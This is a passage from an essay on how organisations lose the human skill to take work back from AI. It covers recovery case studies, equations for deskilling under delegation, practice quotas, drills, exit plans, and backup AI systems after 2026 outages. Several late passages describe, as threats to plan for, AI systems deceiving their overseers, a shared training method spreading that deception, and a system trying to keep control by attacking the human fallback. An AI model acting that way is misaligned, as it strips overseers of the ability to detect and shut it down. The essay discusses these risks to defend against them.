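| Norsk Hydro | Computers and current orders | At once | Probably weeks for most plants | Days to weeks | Staff and retired workers |
| Irish hospitals | Computers and patient records | At once | Four months | Hours for urgent care | Hospital staff, except for radiotherapy |

People mostly write about these episodes when something has gone wrong, so the table can't show how often organisations lose the ability to take work back. It is more useful for seeing what slowed recovery.

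### Patterns and exceptions

AccComp and the captain of China Airlines flight 006 learned how much they had depended on automation only after switching it off, because the work had carried on until then. NNSA and the Navy knew what they had given up, because NNSA had stopped production and the Navy had stopped lessons, and the IRS could see its experts retiring. Organisations that hand work to AI are more likely to be in AccComp's position, because the work carries on. Knowing about the loss is also not enough, since NNSA knew and still dropped its substitute material out of overconfidence.

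Several recoveries depended on an outsider who had kept the skill for other reasons. AccComp's vendor had other customers, Kings Point had to prepare students for the Coast Guard's exam, and Electric Boat was still designing American submarines. But Ukraine's electricity companies needed no outsider, and the Fogbank team worked out for itself something the original makers had never known. The Post Office's difficulty was that the outsider with the knowledge was the supplier it wanted to leave.

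Institutions usually took longer to rebuild than individual skills did. Training a probation officer takes up to 27 months, and AccComp's accountants improved within about two years, but restoring pit production will take decades. Much of that difference comes from construction, money and management rather than forgotten knowledge. Probation is a partial exception, because the institution survived and a shortage of trained people held it back.

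The most important pattern for AI is that whenever rebuilding took years, something covered the gap. The Navy kept its old warheads, the IRS and the Post Office kept their old systems running, and the probation service did less. When attackers removed the automation without warning, the Ukrainian crews could take over within hours because they had never lost the skill. None of these organisations had to spend years rebuilding a lost skill while an essential service was completely down. Irish radiotherapy came closest, but other hospitals could treat some of the patients. A government that had to switch off a deceptive AI system at once might have neither the old system nor the skill, and these cases provide little evidence about what would happen then.

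### A threshold for delegation

Three papers from 2026 use mathematics to study how people lose skills to AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the change in human capability with one equation:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD.

H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate. The learning rate is a, and the rate of loss is b. The first part of the equation represents learning. People learn only from the work they still do, and they learn slowly when they know very little or have almost mastered the job. The second part represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constant e, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning.

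If D stays fixed, capability settles where learning and forgetting balance. Neglecting e, this happens when a(1 − H)(1 − D) = bD, so

H = 1 − (b/a) × D/(1 − D).

Capability reaches zero when the share of work delegated, D, equals a/(a + b), where a is the rate of learning and b is the rate of forgetting. If people learn three times as fast as they forget, the threshold is 75%. Someone who delegates half the work then keeps about two-thirds of full capability, but someone who delegates three-quarters eventually loses almost all of it. With the paper's baseline values, a = 0.05 and b = 0.03, the threshold is 62.5%.

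The same equation gives the time needed to recover once people stop delegating. Reaching H = 0.8 takes about 5.9/a from zero but only 1.4/a from H = 0.5. With a = 0.05, those times are about 119 and 27 units. The paper does not specify the length of a unit, but if it were a week, recovery would take more than two years from zero and about six months from H = 0.5.

Park and colleagues describe recovery as much slower than their own equation implies. They write that it would take about 2,000 time units to get from zero to H = 0.5, and that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their equation gives about 92 units. The 2,000 figure equals 1/(ae), which uses the learning rate at zero skill and ignores how learning speeds up as people improve. Elsewhere they give 77.8 units, which matches the equation if people start at H = 0.01. Falling from 0.8 to 0.01 at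 full delegation would take about 146 units, and climbing back without AI would take about 105, so recovery in this model is no slower than loss, provided that people stop delegating.

They may not stop, because delegation also changes in the full model:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + cD].

K is the AI's capability, g is how strongly people respond to the difference between the AI's capability and their own, and c is social pressure from others who delegate. When the AI is better, people delegate more and practise less, so their capability falls and the AI looks better still. People can end up either doing everything themselves with full skill or delegating everything and having no skill. For any K below 1, both outcomes are stable, meaning small disturbances die away.

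Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call the steepest point, around 0.85, a critical threshold. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied five of the model's settings. But the simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so the collapse comes soon after the AI overtakes them. The reported tests did not vary this starting point, which may partly determine where the threshold falls.

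### Why two similar workers may end up far apart

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, also model skill and delegation together, but in their model a fixed level of delegation causes no collapse. Skill settles at

(1 − D)/(1 − D + rD),

where r is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The table compares the two models when forgetting is a third as strong as learning.

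| Share delegated, held fixed | Final skill, Park and colleagues | Final skill, Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 75% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | Under 1% | 25% |

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how people forget when they have little skill left. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, forgetting slows faster than learning as skill approaches zero, so a little practice always preserves some skill. In Park and colleagues' equation, learning and forgetting slow together, so skill can disappear despite some practice if forgetting is stronger. Nobody has measured which equation fits accountants or programmers, so employers can't assume that 75% is a safe limit.

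When people can change how much they delegate, Huang and Vishnoi also find two stable outcomes, with a sharp boundary between them. In their default example, the AI has a skill of 0.5 and r is 2. A worker who also has a skill of 0.5 will gradually delegate less and become fully skilled if they start by delegating 30% of the work, but will end up delegating everything if they start at 40%. The boundary for these workers is one-third. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary for a worker who matches it is only 11%, and less skilled workers can't safely delegate more than that.

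In their model, the danger is also easy to miss because someone who starts out less skilled than the AI can do better work with it at first, but will eventually do worse than if they had practised alone. A better AI can make the early advantage last longer. The eventual disadvantage depends on the assumption that anyone who practises long enough becomes perfect, and therefore better than the AI. If an AI system will always outperform people at a job, a worker who delegates may never do worse work, and the lost skill matters only if someone has to take the job back.

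### Why a firm may not pay for a fallback

Employers often decide how much work goes to AI, so it matters what they gain from keeping people in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does better work than its employees but sometimes fails. Keeping employees involved lowers output today but gives the firm more skilled people to rely on when the AI is down.

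If workers can't leave, the firm invests less in their skill as the AI becomes more reliable. In an example with invented numbers, training costs $1,000 and lets a worker produce extra work at a rate of $40,000 a year while the AI is down. If the AI is down 5% of the time, the training is worth $2,000 and the firm pays for it. If the AI is down 1% of the time, the training is worth $400 and the firm stops paying for it. Making the AI more capable when it works does not affect this decision, because the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI is down.

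The calculation counts a failure as ordinary lost output. A power cut or a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm to other people than to the firm, so a firm that considers only its own losses will train too little. The model also has only two periods and treats failures as temporary, so it leaves out the value of being able to take the work back permanently.

A firm that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, which gets the skill without paying for it. Singh and colleagues prove that this risk lowers investment in training when workers care little about how much skill a job builds. In one of their examples, two identical firms end up making opposite choices, with one training its workers fully and the other not at all. The firm that doesn't train earns about 4% more per worker.

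If workers care a lot about building skill, firms may offer training to attract them. These firms tend to train people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because involving them in the work reduces output less and the skill they gain is worth more on the job market. A firm that didn't have to compete for workers would train its weakest workers most. More capable AI can also lead competing firms to train more, since in this model workers have more to learn from it. Labour mobility therefore doesn't always weaken people's ability to take work back from AI, but it may leave beginners with less practice.

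### How well the models fit the cases

AccComp's managers behaved much like the firm in Singh and colleagues' model. The program almost never failed, so they saw little reason to pay for training. AccComp, the Navy and the defence ministry also drew on skills that another organisation had paid to maintain, although none of them was competing with that organisation for workers. The model's assumption that workers want jobs that build their skills fits the cases less well. Sue disliked the extra fixed-asset work, and many of METR's developers avoided tasks without AI. But they were reacting to tedious work, and might still choose an employer that offered better training.

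In the other two models, delegation depends on how well people do alone compared with the AI. AccComp's accountants rarely worked alone, so they could not make that comparison. Managers had also introduced the program for everyone at once. The changes at the Navy and the defence ministry also came from decisions at the top, rather than from thousands of people gradually delegating more.

The evidence for the thresholds is weak. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of loss in each of four fields from a single result, so each rate was bound to fit. For endoscopy they used the Polish study's fall in adenoma detection, which gives a loss of 2% a week. At that rate, doctors who did no learning would have about 4% of their skill left after three years. The Japanese hospital found no decline over the same period. Learning would stop the fall well before 4%, but the paper has no measured learning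 rate for endoscopists.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but internet use is very different from delegating mathematics to AI, and schools changed in many other ways over the two decades covered. They accept that they cannot establish the cause, and they call the critical threshold a hypothesis that still needs testing.

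Pilots provide a somewhat better test. In the simulator, they still flew well by hand but struggled with navigation tasks that the computer had taken over entirely. Park and colleagues reasonably count this kind of result as support for their theory, but any theory in which people lose skills they don't practise would also predict it, even one with no threshold.

Their equation also ignores past skill. It predicts that a retired clerk and a complete beginner who both score 0.1 today would improve at the same speed, although the experiments on relearning suggest that the clerk would improve faster. The model therefore probably overestimates the rebuild time for an organisation that can call back its former staff.

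The models of individual skill leave out most of what delayed the real recoveries, including the staff shortage in probation, the late factory for Fogbank and the missing orders at Norsk Hydro.

Park and colleagues account for teachers and training indirectly, through e. If good outside teaching raises e from 0.01 to 0.1, the time needed to reach H = 0.8 from zero falls from 5.9/a to 3.5/a. A higher e reasonably represents AccComp's vendor or the instructors at Kings Point. But e stays constant however much work people delegate, even though in practice teachers retire and courses close when nobody needs them.

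### Many functions at once

In most of these cases, one organisation gave up a skill while others kept it. AI may take over the same function in thousands of organisations within a few years, and the outsiders who would have helped them recover may lose the skill too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cities hand their payroll to AI and 300 experienced clerks remain in the country. As in the earlier example, each clerk can train two recruits at a time in 60 days. One city that needs 12 new clerks can borrow six experienced ones and finish in 60 days. If all 1,000 cities need 12 at once, the 300 clerks can train only 600 of the 12,000 recruits in each 60-day round. Training them all would take 20 rounds, or more than three years, though somewhat less if the early recruits gained enough experience to teach.

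The cities are also more likely to need their clerks at the same time if their systems share a flaw. Suppose ten essential services each have a 2% chance of having to withdraw their AI in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that two or more services have to do so in the same year is about 1.6%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If all ten depend on the same model and any fault affects them all, the chance that all ten must withdraw it together is 2%. The average number of withdrawals is the same in both cases, but in the second the services can't lend each other staff.

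Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model to test a common reply, that workers freed from one task can get better at another. When AI took over only one skill and people spent all the time they saved practising the other, their average capability ended up slightly higher than before, but when AI could do both, people lost both. Real jobs involve more than two skills, and people may keep finding new ones that AI lacks. However, those skills would take time to learn, and they wouldn't help a city take back its payroll if its former clerks had become good at something else.

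Past technologies usually replaced a narrower range of work than AI does. A calculator does arithmetic but can't write to a client or choose a depreciation method. Park and colleagues compared AI models' scores with human experts' on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio of model score to expert score rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4, both from 2023, and to 0.96 for a model from April 2025. Exam scores exaggerate how much of a lawyer's or doctor's work AI can do, but one new model improved on all four tests. An organisation might therefore have to protect its human fallback in several departments in the same year, from a single training budget.

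### More work than people ever did

AI can also take on so much work that people could not do it even if they kept all their skills. Singh and colleagues cite Google's report that AI generated about three-quarters of its new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, with engineers approving it. If AI makes code easier to produce and a company builds more software as a result, its engineers may be unable to maintain it all by hand, even if they are as skilled as ever.

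In an invented example, a bank's staff used to examine 10,000 suspicious payments a day at five minutes each, which took about 120 people. An AI system now examines all 10 million daily payments with the same care, which would take about 120,000 people by hand. The bank could realistically take back only the old job of checking one payment in a thousand. That may no longer be good enough, because customers and regulators will have come to expect less fraud.

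This problem is older than AI, since the IRS could not process its accounts by hand either. But IRS programmers can repair the software, which follows rules that people wrote. The bank can't repair its AI by reading the weights. It can examine a sample of the AI's decisions, but if the AI detects fraud in a way no person ever has, the bank has no former experts to call back or old manual to start from.

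## Ways to keep a human fallback, their costs and the case against them

A bank whose AI examines 10 million payments a day can't keep 120,000 people in reserve. It could afford a few dozen who still examine some payments themselves and could teach others if the bank had to withdraw the AI. Even a small team costs money every year, and there are serious arguments against most organisations paying for one.

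### Practice and reserved work

Staff can practise on exercises or on live work. Exercises are safer, which is why airlines use simulators, but people learn what to expect from them and tend to skip them when they are busy. Live work is harder to skip because somebody is waiting for the result.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that software that assigns tasks should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, purely to preserve their skills. Experts might also have to write down the reasons for a judgement, or how it could go wrong, so that they keep thinking rather than just approving. The paper warns against leaving people only the unusual cases, because they learn to handle those partly through routine work.

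For beginners, the paper proposes software that tracks each person's progress and picks tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. AI would supply a template at first, then gradually withdraw its help. This addresses never-skilling, which practice for experienced staff does not prevent. The paper reports no trial of the design.

The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence. The Japanese hospital in effect reserved half its examination rooms for unaided doctors, and their detection rate held steady. The Polish doctors also still did some examinations without AI, but their rate fell. Neither study shows whether reserving 10% of the work would be enough.

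An organisation that wants to be an intelligent customer of its AI supplier could also use reserved work to keep a small expert team competent. After ten years without that practice, the team would only be skilled at reading the AI's reports.

### What a practice quota might cost

Suppose the city that handed its payroll to AI has people prepare 10% of its 6,000 monthly payslips. A full-time clerk can prepare 400 a month, so these 600 require 1.5 full-time posts. The city divides the work among 15 people in its finance department, who each spend about two days a month preparing 40 payslips and the rest of their time on other work.

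If a full-time post costs $80,000 a year (all the costs here are invented), the practice costs $120,000. Two of the 15 clerks leave each year, and training their replacements for two months costs about $27,000. The total is $147,000 a year, about an eighth of the $1.2 million that 15 full-time clerks would cost.

In an emergency, the 15 could drop their other duties and prepare all 6,000 payslips. The practice would also force the city to keep its rulebook current, because nobody can prepare this month's payslips from eight-year-old rules. The city would therefore avoid most of the 180-day rebuild.

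Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely the city is to need it. If there is a 2% chance each year that the city must withdraw the AI without notice, the quota pays for itself when it prevents a loss of at least

$147,000 / 0.02 = $7.35 million,

or about $1,225 per employee. Several months of missing wages could easily cost people more than that. If the chance is only 0.2%, the loss would have to be $73.5 million, and the city might reasonably let the skill go.

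Mistakes are another drawback. If clerks get 1% of payslips wrong and the AI gets 0.1% wrong, the reserved batch will contain about six errors a month instead of fewer than one. The AI could check each payslip after the clerk finishes it, which would catch most of the errors and still leave the clerk to do the work.

### Drills

A drill tests whether people can take over in time. Some people who work on AI safety have proposed a standard that would require an institution to be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits. In a chemical plant, for example, staff would switch off the AI that recommends settings and sorts alarms, but leave the automatic emergency shutdown on. Operators might have 30 minutes to stabilize the process. The plant would record how long they took, how many errors they made and what share of the staff had ever taken part in a drill.

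The plant would also decide beforehand which warning signs require switching off the AI, and give the operator at the controls authority to do it. Otherwise the operator might spend the first hour looking for a manager to approve it.

A regulator could require organisations to pass such a test before they deploy an AI system. This would catch those with no fallback plan, but staff would find the test easiest at that stage because they had recently been doing the job themselves. The regulator would have to repeat the test after the experienced people had left.

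A three-day drill suits a chemical plant or a hospital better than an office with a monthly cycle. A payroll department that starts its drill on the 10th could pass without preparing any payslips. Its drill has to include a payday, and preferably the end of the tax year.

Outages serve as free, unplanned drills. After Anthropic's Claude models failed on 2 June 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks advised companies in *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) to check how much their programmers depended on AI. It suggested that a 50% drop in speed could point to gaps in documentation and training. But if a tool doubles programmers' speed, losing it will halve that speed even if they have forgotten nothing. A company would learn more by comparing its programmers' speed during the outage with their speed before they had AI.

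### Records and exit plans

Even practised staff need to know the current state of the work before they can take it over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that agents regularly save a snapshot of unfinished work to shared storage in a standard format, so that another agent can resume it. A person could use the same snapshots if the format included a readable note of what the agent had promised and to whom.

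Frimpong's checklist for withdrawing an AI system begins with a formal decision, followed by preserving the system's outputs, decision logs and data. In a later step, the organisation assesses what its staff can still do, using interviews, a review of their decisions and a list of gaps in training. The checklist also covers retraining and makes an official responsible for problems that remain. These steps are useful, but starting them on the day of withdrawal is too late if the supplier has disappeared or the staff have forgotten the work. An organisation could run the staff assessment every year instead.

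Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*). The firm must also be able to leave without harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients (Unified Compliance).

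Although this standard is demanding as written, a bank can plan to meet it by switching to another supplier, without employing anyone who could do the work by hand. If every bank makes the same plan, they may all need the same few suppliers at once.

Organisations also have a reason to avoid finding out how weak their fallback is. Frimpong concedes that his checklist asks them to produce evidence that others could use against them, and that few would adopt it voluntarily. He thinks regulators or large customers would have to require it and protect those who report problems honestly, as aviation does with incident reports. Drills pose the same problem, since a city that fails one can no longer tell its residents that humans are ready to step in.

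### Why people might need to keep the work

The broadest argument for keeping human capacity is that it helps people keep their influence over institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to help. If AI does the work, the government needs them less. People could then lose their influence even if no AI system ever seizes power and each handover looks sensible to whoever approves it.

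On this view, the ability to do essential work without AI is valuable even if the AI never fails. A minister can credibly threaten to withdraw an AI system only if the country can manage without it, and the company that supplies the system will bargain accordingly. Singh and colleagues leave this bargaining value out of their model.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that organisations may put people into a chain of AI decisions merely to take the blame, without giving them real control over the outcome. A doctor who signs an AI system's diagnosis can reasonably be held responsible only if she could have recognised that it was wrong.

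I think the argument about responsibility makes a stronger case for practice quotas. Fifteen practised clerks would protect a city from losing its payroll, but they would not restore the bargaining power of everyone whose work the government no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues' worry would still apply to a country that passed every drill, and addressing it would take political and economic changes far beyond keeping a fallback.

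### Why people might let the skill go

People have abandoned many skills without regretting it, and keeping a skill in practice takes time they could spend on something more useful. When AI does the job better, staff who practise on real cases can also harm the people whose cases they handle.

Colonoscopy shows how reserving cases for practice without AI could harm patients. In the trials that Zhou cites, doctors' adenoma detection rate was eight percentage points higher with AI than without it. If the same difference applied at a hospital that does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and reserves 1,000 for unaided practice, about 80 more patients a year would go home with undetected adenomas. Most of them would probably object if the hospital explained that their doctors had gone without AI to keep in practice.

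The hospital could reduce this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or inspect each part of the bowel before the AI marks anything. Both take extra time, and a recording can't teach a doctor how to move the camera. In some jobs, people may be unable to practise properly without giving somebody worse service.

The US Navy's experience offers some support for letting skills lapse. The Navy suffered no known disaster after it stopped teaching star navigation, and it restored the lessons fairly quickly with help from the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point. This suggests that a few specialist institutions could preserve a skill for everyone else, which would cost much less than having every organisation practise it. This arrangement would work badly if many organisations needed help at once.

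The organisation that decides a skill is obsolete may suffer little of the harm if it is wrong. A power company, for example, shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it still needs field crews, because its customers would be hurt most in a long blackout.

### Another AI system as the fallback

A second AI system can take over in minutes, doesn't lose its skill between uses and can handle 10 million payments a day. An organisation can also test it continuously by giving it the same cases as the main system and comparing the answers. If the main system's supplier goes bankrupt or suddenly raises its prices, a second system is a better fallback than trained people.

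Customers had to rely on such a fallback in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. According to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, the company had about 90 minutes to comply, so an exit plan that assumed six months' notice would have been useless.

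Anthropic's other models kept working. AI Central's *Grounded* recounts that by that evening, programs that tried to use Fable 5 got an error message directing them to an older model, Opus 4.8. For many customers, the easiest fallback was therefore an older model from the same supplier.

NDTV reports that the shutdown disrupted many businesses, and quotes an Indian technology executive who advises companies not to depend on a single AI provider. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier. Few customers could have lost their skills or dismantled their old arrangements in that time, so the episode doesn't show how well they would cope with a shutdown after ten years of use.

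None of these accounts gives the number of customers who turned to people, older models or rivals. Figures from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models, don't show that the suspension in June drove customers to rivals. Chinese models there processed 61.2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in the week to 13 September and American ones 21.8 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But Chinese models had led for 20 weeks, since about the end of April, so the suspension can't have caused their lead.

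Fable 5 came back 19 days later with usage limits and a new filter for sensitive requests, as Montti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. One group of testers said the model's score for fixing bugs had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter passed too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified that result, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Even so, an organisation that plans to wait for its old system to return should allow for it coming back changed.

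### When the backup fails too

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at about the same time and recovered within hours. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected "compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

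Having several suppliers did not fully protect users of Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from different companies. Cursor blamed its problems on failures at Claude and Grok, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Google's Gemini seems to have had much less trouble that day, so customers ready to switch to it could probably have kept working.

Some arithmetic shows why shared faults matter so much. If three suppliers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three are down together for

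0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If all three also rely on a data centre that fails 0.1% of the time, they are down together for nearly nine hours a year. Adding a fourth supplier in the same building would not help.

Suppliers can also share underlying models or training methods. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the term "cognitive monoculture" for heavy dependence on a few underlying models or on similar safety training. If a common training method taught one system to deceive its overseers, competing systems might have learned the same thing. Comparing their answers would not reveal a fault that made them all wrong in the same way.

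A legal order can also remove several systems at once. Anthropic thought the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could already do what the demonstration had shown. It said applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it was right, a customer could not count on a rival's newest model either.

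For this reason, an older AI model or ordinary software may be a better backup. Thoughtworks recommends falling back on simple methods, such as keyword search when AI search fails. These do less, but engineers understand how they fail. The accounting program that AccComp dropped followed fixed rules, and a firm could cheaply keep a similar one running alongside an AI accountant.

### A minimum that people can sustain

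If AI becomes far more capable than people, no amount of practice will let people fully match its performance when they take over. Functions would then run less well under a human fallback, and governments would have to choose which ones need a minimum level of service that people can keep up for months or years. The table gives some invented examples.

| Function | What people might sustain | What the public would give up |
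|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Constant supply for hospitals and water pumps, and a few hours a day for homes | Reliable power at home |
| Benefit payments | The same amount as last month for everyone on the list | Correct payments for new or changed claims |
| Fraud checks | The largest payments and a small random sample | Protection for most ordinary payments |
| Air travel | Fewer flights, spaced further apart | Cheap and frequent flights |
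| Drug discovery | Little or nothing | New drugs, while existing ones remain available |

Limiting the human fallback to essential services makes the staffing manageable. Keeping one person at each of 500 substations around the clock would take 2,100 people, but covering only the 50 that supply hospitals and water pumps would take 210. The government would still have to maintain manual switches there, train replacements and make sure the instructions don't depend on the AI.

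People who favour letting skills go could accept most of this, since nobody would have to practise drug discovery by hand. The remaining disagreement is about how likely all the available AI systems are to become unusable together, and how bad a few months without electricity would be. I think the severity should carry more weight, because nobody can estimate the likelihood with any confidence.

A sustainable minimum also lets officials act on weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a deceptive AI system in charge of the grid would do 100 units of harm. Switching it off would do 60 units of harm if the power failed everywhere, but only 20 if crews could supply the essential sites. An official who wants to minimise expected harm should switch it off once she thinks the chance of deception is above 60% without such crews, or above 20% with them. Officials may never get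 proof that a very capable system is deceiving people, so this difference could determine whether anyone acts.

People would need other safeguards to catch the system or switch it off, because the fallback would not make either easier. A system trying to keep control might attack the fallback first, so any minimum fallback should include the means to organise the human takeover, such as phones that work without AI and a printed list of people to call. In Ukraine, the attackers opened the electricity companies' breakers and also flooded their phone lines.
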